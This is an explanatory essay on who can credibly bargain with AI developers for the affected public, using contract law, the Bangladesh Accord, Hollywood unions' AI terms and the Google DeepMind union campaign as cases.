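# Who can credibly bargain with AI developers on behalf of the affected public

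## What would make someone a credible bargainer for the public?

AI developers are the companies that build AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A fairly small number of people inside them decide what to build, what to train it on and when to release it. The affected public is the people whose lives those decisions change and who have no formal say in them. For instance, after OpenAI released ChatGPT free online in November 2022, teachers soon had to rethink the homework they set, and freelance writers had to compete with a product trained on other people's writing.

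Many people and groups might claim to speak for the affected public, including a writers' union, the town next to a new data centre, an advocacy group, or a citizens' assembly, with members chosen by lottery to mirror the population. So might outside researchers who test models, members of an oversight board, a US state's attorney general (its chief legal officer), or a lawyer who brings a class action on behalf of everyone with the same complaint.

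Some of these bodies bargain and others are only consulted, though the two are easy to confuse. Bargaining means offering or withholding something the other side wants in order to get a commitment. Consultation means only asking for views. A company can sincerely consult ten thousand users in a survey and then do what it had already planned without breaking a promise, because the survey didn't commit it to anything.

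It also matters whom the bargainer negotiates with, because a company can only make promises about what it controls. A newspaper that buys access to a chatbot can promise its reporters that the chatbot won't write their stories, but it can't promise anything about how the AI developer trains the model. A data-centre developer, which builds the sites where AI runs, can promise a town less noise, but that promise doesn't change the models, which another company will often run.

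### Four tests

Four questions help to sort the credible bargainers from the rest.

1. Mandate: did the people represented authorise this bargainer, and can they withdraw that authority?
2. Leverage: what does the company lose if it reaches no agreement?
3. Enforceability: can an identified party take the resulting promise to a court, arbitrator or regulator able to order a remedy?
4. Independence: is the bargainer free from money, access or pressure that the company controls?

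Passing one of these tests is little evidence of passing the others. An association of 5,000 translators that elects its leaders and covers all its costs through dues would do well on mandate and independence. But if it asked an AI developer to stop training on its members' translations, the developer could ignore the request, because it employs none of them, buys nothing from them and would lose nothing by staying silent. A bank that spends $50 million a year on the same developer's models could get a clause that bars training on its documents, and could sue if the developer broke it. The bank would have leverage and enforceability, but nobody elected it to speak for the public, and the clause would protect only the bank. If the developer gave the translators a grant to host a yearly dialogue, it would be funding their meetings but still wouldn't have promised to stop training on their work.

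### What makes a promise enforceable

A court could do little to enforce the statement "We are committed to sharing the benefits of AI with creative workers." An enforceable contract might instead have a named developer agree to pay a named association $200 for every book on an attached list, by 1 March, in return for a licence to train on those books, with disputes going to an arbitrator who may order payment. The parties are identifiable, and the terms are precise enough for a stranger to tell whether the developer kept them. The association gives something in exchange, which English and American courts generally look for before they will enforce a promise as a contract. The contract also provides a forum to decide disputes and a remedy, without which the association could win its case but receive only a declaration that it was right.

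Normally only the parties to a contract can sue to enforce it, and the affected public are rarely parties to anything an AI developer signs. The main exception is the third-party beneficiary, an outsider whom the contract was meant to benefit. RVCC's *Third-Party Rights*, a college textbook chapter, gives the example of a life insurer that promises a policyholder to pay his wife $100,000 when he dies. She can sue for the money although she signed nothing. Someone who just happens to gain from a contract is an incidental beneficiary and cannot sue.

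Courts can read this exception narrowly. In *Doe v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc* (2009), workers at factories in Bangladesh, China and three other countries sued the retailer over their working conditions. Wal-Mart's supplier contracts set labour standards and stated that Wal-Mart "will undertake affirmative measures, such as on-site inspection", to monitor them. The workers argued that this was a promise made for their benefit. Judge Gould, writing for a US federal appeals court, disagreed. The paragraph was titled "Right of Inspection", and it set penalties for suppliers that failed to comply but none for Wal-Mart if it didn't inspect, so the court concluded that Wal-Mart had reserved a right to inspect without taking on a duty to do so. The workers also pointed to the suppliers' own promises of decent conditions. But the suppliers had made those promises to Wal-Mart, and a third-party beneficiary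 can recover only from the party that made the promise, so the workers could not enforce the standards against Wal-Mart.

California's highest court later set out the state's test more fully in *Goonewardene v. ADP, LLC*, a 2019 opinion by Cantil-Sakauye. The court refused to let an employee sue her employer's payroll company for breach of its contract with the employer. As Advocate Magazine's *ADP screwed up your pay check?* explains, an outsider who is likely to benefit from a contract can sue only if providing that benefit was a motivating purpose of the contracting parties. The lawsuit must also fit the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations.

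An outsider should assume that a reassuring clause in someone else's contract gives them nothing unless the drafters made clear that it was meant to benefit them. The contract can solve this problem by naming the beneficiaries and stating that they may sue. Alternatively, their representative can become a party to it.

### When a promise holds

A company can have a perfectly enforceable promise hanging over it and still find it worthwhile to break. If it only counts money, it will keep the promise when

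chance of enforcement × penalty > gain from breaking it.

If a company faces a 30% chance of a $10 million penalty for breaking a promise, the expected cost of breaking it is $3 million. The threat therefore deters only breaches worth less than that to the company. The company would still commit a breach worth $50 million and treat the penalty as a business expense.

The 30% is the product of several chances. Suppose there is a 50% chance that anyone outside the company notices the breach, a 75% chance that someone who notices has both standing (the legal right to bring the claim) and the money to sue, and an 80% chance that they win. If outsiders cannot see inside the company, the first chance is close to zero, and a tenfold increase in the penalty barely helps. A right to information can therefore be more useful to a bargainer than a clause promising large damages.

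Customers, staff and the other party can also penalize a company for breaking its promise. Suppose that exposure would cost the company a further $4 million in lost customers and departing staff. At a 50% chance of exposure, this adds $2 million to the expected cost of a breach. If the other party would then end a relationship worth another $5 million to the company, that adds $2.5 million, and the promise now deters breaches worth up to $7.5 million. But both additions depend on people finding out and caring, and the value of future dealings shrinks as the relationship nears its end, for example when the company is about to leave town.

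The formula doesn't capture one remedy well. An arbitrator who can quickly order a company to keep its promise takes away what the company would gain by breaking it, instead of charging for the breach. This may be the only effective remedy against a very rich company.

### The Bangladesh Accord

The best benchmark comes from the clothing industry, where workers were in a similar position because foreign brands that did not employ them had great influence over the safety of their factories. On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, mostly garment workers. Large cracks had appeared the day before. Shortly before the collapse, auditors working to a voluntary industry standard had visited two of the factories inside (Donaghey and Reinecke, 2017, *When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility*).

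Within weeks, two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) with a group of clothing brands. Eight Bangladeshi unions joined them, and more than 200 brands eventually signed. Because the unions were parties to the agreement, they did not have to persuade a judge that it was meant to benefit them, as the Wal-Mart workers had tried and failed to do.

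The agreement required brands to make their supplier factories accept inspections and carry out repairs on a mandatory timetable, and to stop buying from those that refused. Brands also had to agree prices or other support that made the repairs affordable, and to keep up their orders for at least two years where this was commercially viable. Each paid up to $500,000 a year towards the programme. It is harder to identify what the unions gave in return. They helped with training, but their signature was probably more valuable, since it came when brands badly needed outsiders to vouch for them.

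Company money usually threatens independence, so the drafters added safeguards. Unions and companies had equal numbers of seats on the steering committee, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency. The chief inspector could not work for either side, and the committee could not interfere with inspections or the publication of reports unless there was clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence. Inspection reports had to be published within about six weeks. Any party could bring a dispute to the committee, appeal to binding arbitration, and then have a court in the losing company's home country enforce the award.

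The unions used this power twice, filing against one brand in July 2016 and another that October, according to *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018), a press release from the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which administered the cases. They alleged that the brands had neither made factories fix hazards on time nor helped make the repairs affordable. In September 2017 the arbitrators ruled that they could hear the claims and ordered that the brands' names stay secret. Both brands settled before the hearing planned for March 2018.

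The second settlement, in January 2018, came to $2.3 million. IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018) breaks this into $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 for a fund that supports the unions' work in supply chains. The terms of the first settlement, from December 2017, are confidential, according to the law firm Freshfields in *Update on Bangladesh Accord and landmark arbitration rulings*. When both cases closed in July 2018, IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018) put the brands' payments towards repairs at "more than US$2.3 million", but the exact total is not public.

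Two million dollars across 150 factories is only about $13,000 each, and filing the cases may have achieved more than the money. When the unions brought the second case, none of that brand's known suppliers had finished the required repairs. A year later, one supplier had gone from roughly 50% complete to more than 90%, though many others were still near 50%. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Termination Order* (2018), the parties in the first case suspended proceedings on 23 November 2017, the day after the arbitrators' latest order on handing over documents. The brand may have feared disclosure more than damages, although the timing alone can't prove it. The unions had to pay €150,000 in deposits for the two cases, even with the law firm Covington & Burling representing them for free. A bargainer without free lawyers should put a lower number into the formula.

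The safety record is good, though progress was slower than the unions wanted. By January 2018, inspectors had visited more than 1,800 factories and identified over 118,500 hazards, and factories had fixed 83% of those found in the first round of inspections. *Binding Power* (Anner 2018) calls the gains in building safety dramatic and credits them largely to the binding agreement, but notes long delays in finishing the repairs.

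The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety offers a comparison for judging how much of this came from the Accord being binding. Gap, Wal-Mart and other mostly North American companies set up the Alliance in July 2013 instead of signing the Accord. No union signed it. According to its founding documents, its primary purpose was to further the members' "common business interests" through safer factories, and it legally bound them only to pay their fees. Yet it too inspected factories, published reports and cut off suppliers that wouldn't make repairs. According to its final report, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* (2018), 93% of faults were corrected.

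That looks better than the Accord's record, but the figures cover different factories at different dates, and the Alliance had dropped 178 factories for lack of progress. The Alliance was plainly better at getting money to workers when an unsafe factory closed. Its fund paid them up to two months' wages directly, often within days. The Accord entitled workers to four months' pay from their employer after a permanent closure, but Donaghey and Reinecke found that, of the eight factories that had closed permanently, one had paid in full, three had paid in part and four had reached no final settlement. Some of the union officials who had signed the Accord told the researchers that they preferred the Alliance's speed.

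Donaghey and Reinecke also argue that the Alliance's quality was partly due to the Accord, because Alliance members knew that critics would compare the two. This seems plausible but is hard to test. Kabeer, Huq and Sulaiman (2020), in *Paradigm Shift or Business as Usual?*, report that other researchers regard the two schemes as much the same, and their own survey of workers could not separate the schemes' effects. The comparison does establish that, while both schemes could punish a factory, only the Accord allowed parties outside the companies to bring a claim against a brand.

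The Accord was weakest on mandate, because most of the workers it protected had never chosen the organisations that negotiated it. Kabeer and colleagues cite an estimate that only 5 to 10% of workers in the industry belonged to a union, and at the time of the disaster unions had registered in just 65 of about 1,500 Accord factories. But workers could still use the agreement. After one factory in Dhaka forced out nine workers in a dispute over safety complaints, the Accord's staff ordered the factory to reinstate them with back pay if it wanted to keep supplying Accord brands, and it did.

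The labour groups' leverage came from the Rana Plaza disaster. Before it, they had offered the brands a binding agreement that needed only four companies to take effect, but too few signed. Gap spent much of 2011 in talks and then announced in October 2012 that it would monitor its factories itself, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *History Bangladesh safety accord*. The main change by the following May was that refusing would look worse. That pressure has lasted surprisingly well. The International Accord, the successor agreement, which also covers Pakistan, reported a record 300 brands in 2026. But signing is still voluntary, and the unions cannot take a company to arbitration under an agreement it never signed. Early that year, IndustriALL (2026) complained that four brands that buy from Pakistan, including Hugo Boss, did not intend to sign the renewed agreement there.

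## What have unions written into contracts about AI?

The labour groups behind the Bangladesh Accord could not get most brands to sign until after a disaster. A union whose members work for the companies it bargains with can create its own leverage by striking. AI was one cause of two Hollywood strikes in 2023. Writers stopped work for 148 days, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023), and actors for 118, according to a member booklet from their union, SAG-AFTRA (2023).

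In collective bargaining, a union negotiates one contract for everyone who does a certain kind of work for the employers that sign it. SAG-AFTRA, the Writers Guild of America (WGA) and the Directors Guild of America (DGA) each negotiate with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which bargains for the big studios and streaming services. Members elect each union's leaders and vote on whether to accept the contract those leaders negotiate, which gives them control over their bargainers that most of the Bangladeshi garment workers didn't have.

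A union that thinks a studio has broken the contract can file a grievance, a formal written complaint. If the two sides can't settle it, an arbitrator hears the case and issues a binding decision. The WGA's contract text (2026) lists the New York arbitrators by name, which makes it harder for a studio to stall by arguing about who should decide.

None of the three unions had to strike in 2026. In the America's Work Force Union Podcast episode *SAG-AFTRA's Crabtree-Ireland on AI Protections and Pension Merger*, the actors' chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said this was because talks began about four months earlier than usual and the studios clearly remembered what the 2023 strikes had cost them. If he is right, a strike can keep giving unions leverage for years after it ends.

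### Writers: credit, pay and training

The writers' 2023 terms mostly protect credit and pay. A studio could otherwise save money by having a chatbot produce a poor first draft and then paying a human the lower fee for a rewrite. The contract prevents this by not counting AI output as literary material. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that a writer who receives an AI-generated screenplay counts as its first writer and gets the corresponding pay and credit. The studio must also disclose any AI-generated material it hands over, and it can't require a writer to use AI tools. A writer who wants to use them needs the studio's consent.

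The main effect of these rules is to remove what a studio saves by generating a script with AI if a human then has to work on it. None of them forbids a studio from generating one.

The 2023 contract also entitles the guild to meet each studio at least twice a year to discuss how it uses generative AI. These meetings are consultation, since the studio only has to talk, but they help the guild check whether studios are following the other rules. According to Written By, the guild's magazine, the guild met every major studio and saw no evidence that any was using AI to write scripts or assigning writers to work on AI-written material.

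The main addition in 2026 is that a studio must notify the guild in writing if it licenses writers' scripts to train an AI system, and must meet to discuss the licence if the guild asks. This applies only if a "non-affiliated third party" pays the studio for the licence, and the system is commercially available to the public and meant to create new outputs. A studio that trained a private model on its own scripts would not have to notify the guild. On this wording, Amazon would not have to give notice either if its film studio passed scripts to the Amazon teams that build AI models, because the two are affiliated.

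The contract does not require the studio to share the money either. The meeting covers "remuneration, if any", under a confidentiality agreement. A studio could collect $50 million for a licence, send the notice, attend the meeting and pay the writers nothing without breaking this clause. But the guild has kept its right to argue that other parts of the contract, or the law, prohibit training on writers' work.

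### Actors: copies of real people

The actors' contracts go further, perhaps because a copied face is easier to recognise than a copied writing style. A digital replica is a computer-made copy of a real performer's voice or likeness. SAG-AFTRA's memorandum of agreement, *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), generally requires a studio to get the actor's consent before using a replica in new scenes. The request must describe the intended use in reasonably specific terms.

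If the replica performs scenes that the actor would otherwise have performed in person, the studio must estimate how many days the work would have taken and pay the actor for them. If an actor works for one day and the replica then does four days' worth of scenes, the studio would normally pay the actor for all five days. The actor also gets any residuals (payments due when a studio shows the work again) that the scenes would have earned if performed in person. One of the exceptions is that the studio owes nothing extra if the actor's existing fee would have covered the additional days.

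The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes changes that close several gaps in those rules.

| Issue | 2023 terms | 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Replicas built from ordinary footage, without a scan | Less explicit | The consent and pay rules for replicas of hired actors apply |
| Dubbing into another language with a replica | No consent needed | Consent needed if main filming starts on or after 1 July 2027 |
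| Replicas that the studio did not create itself | Consent needed, with pay left to negotiation | Pay of at least the day-performer rate, plus residuals where a human would earn them |
| Altering a performance | No consent needed if it stays substantially as scripted, performed or recorded | "Scripted" means a script the actor had by the last day of performing the scene |
| Training AI on performances | Regular talks about payment, "if any" | Written notice of paid outside licences, and a meeting on request |

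Another change protects the union's leverage by barring studios from using an actor's replica during a strike when they need consent and the actor could refuse to work. Without this rule, a studio might keep filming with replicas of striking actors.

### Directors: control of the footage

In 2023, the directors had already won a ban on using generative AI to replace duties that DGA members perform, as Playback's *DGA ratifies new contract, will not join WGA on picket lines* reported. The DGA (2026) renewed that rule in June and added a second, which gives the director the same authority over a shot whether it comes from a camera or a computer. DGA's *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026) sums this up as "footage is footage." The second rule doesn't limit how much footage a studio may generate, so it wouldn't help a camera operator whose shot was replaced by a generated one.

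The studios will also pay for a programme to train DGA members in using AI, and they agreed to meet with the guild if they license material for AI training. *DGA Members Ratify Four-Year Contract* describes the agreement to meet as a promise to bargain over any compensation that may be due. It also calls this consistent with the writers' and actors' terms, though those promise only a discussion. *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, a comparison of the three deals by the employment law firm Jackson Lewis, adds that the directors obtained some transparency about how studios use generative AI.

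### A dispute over a synthetic performer

The hardest question for the actors was how to handle synthetic performers, which look like real humans but aren't recognisable as anyone in particular, have no human voice actor, and fill roles the studio hired nobody to play. The best-known example is Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress. In 2023 the union obtained only notice and a chance to bargain over "appropriate consideration, if any". Its bulletin *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Synthetic Performer vs Digital Replica* (2024) notes that "consideration" can include more than pay, but the studios had not promised to give any.

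In the 2026 contract, studios also agree that they do not intend to use a synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production. For example, a studio that wants a synthetic to play a detective's elderly neighbour in a television series must first notify the union, then show what the synthetic adds compared with both a human actor and a digital replica of one.

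The second comparison makes the test much harder to pass. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, Crabtree-Ireland expects studios to argue that some scenes are too dangerous for a human or physically impossible. The union would reply that a replica of a member could do the same scene, with that member's consent and for pay. He also expects studios to argue that some characters are themselves artificial. An elderly neighbour who makes tea would be hard to justify on any of these grounds. But the contract doesn't define "significant additional value", so a studio might argue that the neighbour meets the test because the money saved paid for a better car chase.

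The notice opens a bargaining period of about 26 days. The period itself is a burden on the studio, which has to book stages, crew and other actors around it. If the two sides don't agree and the studio goes ahead anyway, the union can take the case to arbitration and seek damages.

According to the summary of the 2026 terms, this right belongs to the union. The actor who would have played the neighbour would have trouble bringing a claim anyway, because the studio never held auditions and nobody can say who lost the part. A viewer who dislikes watching synthetic actors isn't a party to the contract and is at most an incidental beneficiary, who cannot sue. Crabtree-Ireland warned that actors on non-union productions have none of these protections and should be careful about which AI rights they sign away.

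The arbitrator can probably award only money. The 2023 contract limited remedies for breaches of its AI clauses to monetary damages, and the 2026 summary mentions only damages for synthetics. If so, the studio could keep the synthetic neighbour in the series and pay for the breach. The size of the award therefore matters a lot, and the 2026 wording helps the union because damages can exceed what a human would have earned.

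Suppose the role would have paid $50,000 and the union has a 70% chance of winning in arbitration. If the arbitrator could award only the lost wages, the expected penalty would be $35,000, and the studio would come out $15,000 ahead by breaking the contract. A penalty equal to the saving can't deter a studio that cares only about money unless the union is certain to win. If the likely award were $200,000, the expected penalty would be $140,000, and hiring a human would be cheaper.

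Before the talks, many people expected the union to propose a simpler solution, the so-called Tilly tax. A studio would have paid the equivalent of a human's wage into a fund whenever it used a synthetic performer. That would have removed the saving on wages without any argument about value. Two studio sources told TheWrap that the idea was a nonstarter because synthetic performers were still hypothetical for the studios.

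The podcast describes the damages that replaced it as "potentially unlimited", which overstates the contract summary. The summary sets no cap, but it doesn't guarantee that an arbitrator will award more than the actor's wage. Crabtree-Ireland argues that this uncertainty deters studios. That seems right for the first studio to try it, although one small award would weaken the deterrent considerably.

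No arbitration award under any of these AI clauses seems to be public yet. The clauses may deter studios, breaches may go unnoticed, or studios may have had little reason to test them. In October 2025, however, the law firm MSK (2025) announced that it had defeated SAG-AFTRA in a related arbitration over a studio's reuse of scenes from a film in its sequel. The arbitrator rejected the union's argument that the studio should have negotiated separately with the highly paid actors in those scenes. The dispute didn't involve AI, but it arose under the same basic agreement and shows that arbitrators won't always read a vague clause the union's way.

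### How many members approved

Actors approved their contract on 4 June 2026, according to SAGindie's *SAG-AFTRA TV/Theatrical Contract Updates (2026)* (2026). *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* reported that 91.4% of voters were in favour, but only 19.3% of eligible members voted. Fewer than 18% of eligible members therefore voted yes.

Low turnout might only mean that most members expected the contract to pass and didn't mind. They could have rejected it, which is more power than most people affected by AI have over anyone who speaks for them. But Hollywood unions can get more members to vote. The directors' 2023 contract won 87% approval on a 41% turnout, a record for their guild. In 2026 the guild announced that members had ratified by an "overwhelming margin" but gave no figures (DGA, 2026).

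The vote also covered the whole contract, so a member who thought the AI terms were weak could reasonably have voted yes for the other terms. The actors' deal included annual raises of 3% and a pension merger that should let nearly 1,000 more members a year qualify for a pension.

### Did the writers trade AI terms for health care?

RedShark News' *No more strikes?* calls the writers' AI safeguards "notably weaker" than the actors' and suggests that the writers traded AI enforcement for $321 million for their health plan.

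The WGA (2026) says it made the health fund a key focus of the talks because work had become scarcer and the plan's in-network costs had risen by 13% a year since 2019. A writer had to earn nearly $190,000 a year for contributions to cover the average cost of care, and many on the plan earned less. About $280 million of the $321 million is new money from the companies, and most of the rest comes from a parental leave fund that had collected more than it needed. The guild also says the contract keeps every AI protection from 2023 and adds the notice of training licences.

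It's hard to prove that the writers gave up AI terms for this money, because nobody outside the talks knows what the studios would have offered if the guild had asked for less on health. There is better evidence that they agreed to a longer contract for it. *SAG-AFTRA reaches tentative deal with studios in bid to avoid strikes* reports that the writers accepted four years, instead of the usual three, in exchange for the health money. RedShark News describes a longer period without strikes as the studios' top priority in that year's negotiations.

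The fourth year matters for AI because unions normally give up the right to strike while a contract is in force. The writers' contract runs until 1 May 2030 and the actors' until 30 June. Crabtree-Ireland recalls that ChatGPT turned AI from a theoretical concern into an immediate crisis within a few months. If something similar happens in 2027, the unions can call meetings, file grievances and bargain over individual synthetics, but they probably can't strike for better terms.

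The actors are less exposed to this than the writers. Ivy Kagen Bierman, a lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, told TheWrap that bargaining over each synthetic performer would let the union and studios work out the rules on real projects as the technology changes. The writers have no equivalent process. They can ask for a meeting, but there is no agreed standard a studio must satisfy before it licenses their scripts for AI training.

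### What has changed at AI developers?

So far the contracts seem to have changed very little at AI developers. The companies that signed are studios, which use AI and sometimes supply material to train it. OpenAI could train a video model on Hollywood films without breaching any of these contracts, because it isn't a party to them. Crabtree-Ireland gave this as a reason for not seeking a complete ban on synthetics. AI companies outside the union's reach could ignore a ban, and the studios feared competing with them.

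Writers also have trouble challenging AI developers directly, because the studios usually own the copyright in their scripts. In December 2024 the guild wrote to the heads of seven companies, including Disney, Netflix and Sony, urging them to stop what it called the theft of writers' work. It has also backed bills that would force AI developers to disclose their training data, and in October 2026 it joined briefs supporting the New York Times in its lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI. These efforts may work, but they depend on persuading studios, legislators and judges, and the guild has no contract with OpenAI to enforce. Book authors did get money from an AI developer, Anthropic, through a class action rather than a union contract.

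The notice clauses might have some indirect effect. If an AI developer pays a studio for scripts, the guild should learn about the deal and can use that information in its next negotiation. But a training licence is much easier to hide than a synthetic actor, which has to appear on screen.

The actors' rule on selling replicas could extend to AI developers. A studio that sells a replica stays responsible for how the buyer treats it, unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer agrees in writing to follow the replica rules and accept arbitration. A developer that bought replicas on those terms would be bound by them, which would protect the actors whose replicas it bought but not anyone whose films it had copied.

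SAG-AFTRA has also dealt directly with at least one AI company, Narrativ. The union's timeline of AI bargaining records an August 2024 agreement that lets members license copies of their voices to Narrativ for audio advertisements. Narrativ needed those voices, and the members could sell or withhold them. The timeline also lists OpenAI among the supporters of the NO FAKES Act, a bill that would give people a property right in their voice and likeness. OpenAI's support may have helped the union's campaign, but it doesn't show that the studio contracts changed how OpenAI builds its models.

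The unions won most of these terms by striking, but a strike also has little force against an AI developer. If actors walk out, Disney has to stop filming, while OpenAI can keep training its models. Only a walkout by OpenAI's own staff would put that training at risk.

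## Can employees of AI companies bargain over how the technology is used?

Google's staff have pushed the company out of one military project without a union or a contract. In 2018 thousands of them signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to bring AI into drone operations, and several resigned. Google gave up the work and published a commitment not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It quietly removed that commitment from its website in February 2025, as Nolan reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026).

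Nobody could take Google to court over the removal, because the staff had won only a public statement. Protesting again didn't work either. In spring 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models in classified networks for "any lawful purpose", although more than 600 employees had signed a letter opposing the deal. Current and former employees told Nolan that cost-cutting, AI spending and layoffs across the industry had weakened their position since 2018.

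Project Maven continued after Google's involvement ended, and it has reportedly helped to select targets in the Iran war (Computer Weekly, *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*).

### The DeepMind campaign

On 5 May 2026 two British unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, asked Google to recognise them as the representatives of about 1,000 staff at the London office of Google DeepMind, its AI lab. Recognition would oblige Google to negotiate with the unions. The staff campaigning for recognition wanted Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI, restore the weapons pledge, create an independent ethics oversight body and let individuals refuse to work on a project for moral reasons.

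In a vote of CWU members at DeepMind, 98% had backed the request. Google answered that there had been "no vote to unionize", which was a fair objection because only union members had voted. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) gives the percentage but not the number of voters. If 200 of the 1,000 staff were members and all of them voted, 98% would be 196 people, or about a fifth of the office.

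On 20 May Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered to meet them through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service. *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (Muvija M, 2026) reports that this opened a period of 20 working days for talks, which the two sides could extend. If talks fail, a union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent tribunal that can order an employer to recognise it.

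Google still hadn't recognised the unions by 1 December, but staff were due to vote soon. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the union would represent 1,200 people if it won the vote. According to Stan (2026) in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, Google had also agreed in November to let a different union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces.

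Winning a ballot has become easier. Until April 2026 a union needed a majority of the votes and the support of 40% of the workers it would represent, which at DeepMind would be 480 people. A simple majority of votes cast is now enough, according to the government notice *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026). If only 300 people voted, 151 of them could give the unions authority to bargain for all 1,200. The organisers hope more than half the office will vote. A high turnout would make it much harder for Google to argue that most staff never asked for a union.

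### What Google would have to discuss

Even if the unions won the ballot, Google would not have to discuss the Pentagon with them. Under the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992*, compulsory recognition covers only negotiations "relating to pay, hours and holidays", unless both sides agree to add other subjects. DeepMind's management is already relying on this limit, according to Steinhorn. Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, from a wider campaign by the same two unions, also stays within the limit, asking for bargaining only on those three subjects.

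The limit is somewhat looser than it sounds. In *British Airline Pilots Association v Jet2.Com Ltd* (2017), the airline Jet2 had refused to negotiate over most of a union's proposed system for drawing up pilots' rosters. It argued that the law covered only terms an individual pilot could enforce, or at most the "core" issues of pay, hours and holidays. The Court of Appeal rejected both arguments, ruling that a procedure for setting hours relates to hours even if it gives no pilot a personal right. But it added that whether a proposal relates to the three subjects is a question of degree, and that some links will be "too remote or indirect".

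A demand to end a military contract almost certainly would not count as a matter relating to pay. Revenue from the contract may help to pay Google's researchers, but if that were enough, every business decision would relate to pay. The right to refuse a project is less clear. The court gave performance-related pay as an example of pay that depends on a process, so the unions could propose that refusing military work must never lower anyone's performance rating or bonus. Google would probably have to negotiate over that.

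Google wouldn't have to accept the proposal, since a duty to negotiate is not a duty to agree, as the Court of Appeal stressed. If the two sides can't settle on a bargaining procedure, the CAC can impose a legally binding one, but the only remedy for a breach is an order to follow the procedure. A court could therefore make Google attend a meeting about bonuses, but couldn't make it agree to them.

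The narrow scope was deliberate. When Parliament debated the rule, a minister called the three subjects "a minimalist selection" that both sides would probably find restrictive, giving them a reason to agree on something broader. Google might, for example, accept talks on military work in return for a three-year pay deal, though so far it has shown no sign of wanting to.

Even a broader agreement might not be enforceable. British law presumes that a collective agreement isn't a binding contract unless it is in writing and states that the parties intend it to be one. The Jet2 judgment discusses an earlier case in which British Airways had agreed minimum crew numbers with its unions. When crew members tried to enforce the agreement, the court held that it was "binding only in honour", partly because a few individuals could otherwise have grounded a flight. A court could easily treat a restored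 weapons pledge the same way. A right to refuse work is more likely to be enforceable if it is in each employee's own contract, since the employee could then sue.

### Striking over a customer

How staff phrase a demand can also affect whether they can strike over it. A British union is generally protected from being sued for organising a strike only if the strike concerns a trade dispute, which broadly means a dispute about employment. In *British Broadcasting Corporation v Hearn* (1977), union members at the BBC threatened to block the satellite broadcast of the Cup Final because viewers in apartheid South Africa could receive it. The Court of Appeal decided this was not a trade dispute. But the senior judge, Lord Denning, suggested it could have become one if the union had first asked for a term in its members' contracts excusing them from such broadcasts.

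By analogy, a strike to make Google stop working for the Pentagon would be legally risky, while a strike for a contractual right to refuse Pentagon work would be less so. But the second demand is much weaker, because Google could grant it and give the work to someone who doesn't object.

DeepMind staff have also discussed "research strikes", in which they would keep working but avoid anything likely to significantly improve products such as Gemini. Managers could find this hard to detect, since research often fails for ordinary reasons. But the union would also find it hard to prove to Google that the strike was having an effect.

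### The American rule

Under US law, an employer must bargain over mandatory subjects, which are wages, hours and other terms and conditions of employment. Either side may raise other subjects, but neither may make agreement on them a condition of signing a contract. A federal appeals court explained in *N.L.R.B. v. Sheet Metal Workers Intern. Ass'n, Local Union No. 38* that a subject is mandatory only if it settles some aspect of the relationship between employer and employees. A military contract instead settles an aspect of Google's relationship with a customer.

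The Supreme Court has taken a similar view of an employer's choice of customers. In *First National Maintenance Corporation v. National Labor Relations Board* (1981), a company that supplied cleaners to a nursing home ended the contract and dismissed its staff there. The court held that the company had to bargain over the effects on its workers but not over the decision itself. If an employer doesn't have to bargain over dropping a customer even when workers lose their jobs as a result, it is hard to see why Google would have to bargain over keeping a customer.

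| Demand | Compulsory bargaining in Britain | US law |
|---|---|---|
| End a military contract | Almost certainly outside | Employer may refuse to discuss it |
| Restore the weapons pledge | Almost certainly outside | Employer may probably refuse to discuss it |
| Let staff refuse projects | Doubtful, unless tied to pay | Probably mandatory, as a term of employment |
| Protect the pay of staff who refuse | Probably inside | Mandatory |

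Some American reformers want to widen the list of subjects that employers must bargain over. Clean Slate for Worker Power's *Clean Slate Mandatory Subjects of Bargaining* (2022) proposes to include any decision that directly affects workers' terms of employment, including whether their jobs continue to exist. That would have helped the nursing home's cleaners, but it would do less for DeepMind's campaigners, because the people most affected by a military contract don't work for Google.

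### The ZeniMax contract

Microsoft's agreement with video-game testers is an example of what a union can obtain within the American limits. In June 2022, when Microsoft needed regulators to approve its purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard, it signed a neutrality agreement with the Communications Workers of America (CWA), a separate union from Britain's CWU. Microsoft promised not to oppose organising at Activision after the purchase, and to send unresolved disagreements to fast arbitration. The CWA, which had earlier raised concerns about the purchase, then told regulators it supported the deal.

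Microsoft took the same neutral approach at ZeniMax, a group of game studios it already owned, and recognised a union of about 300 testers there in January 2023. That December the two sides agreed terms on AI, and the testers ratified their first full contract in June 2025. ZeniMax must notify the union when its use of AI may affect members' work, and must bargain over those effects if the union asks. The terms also set a goal of using AI to support workers without harming them.

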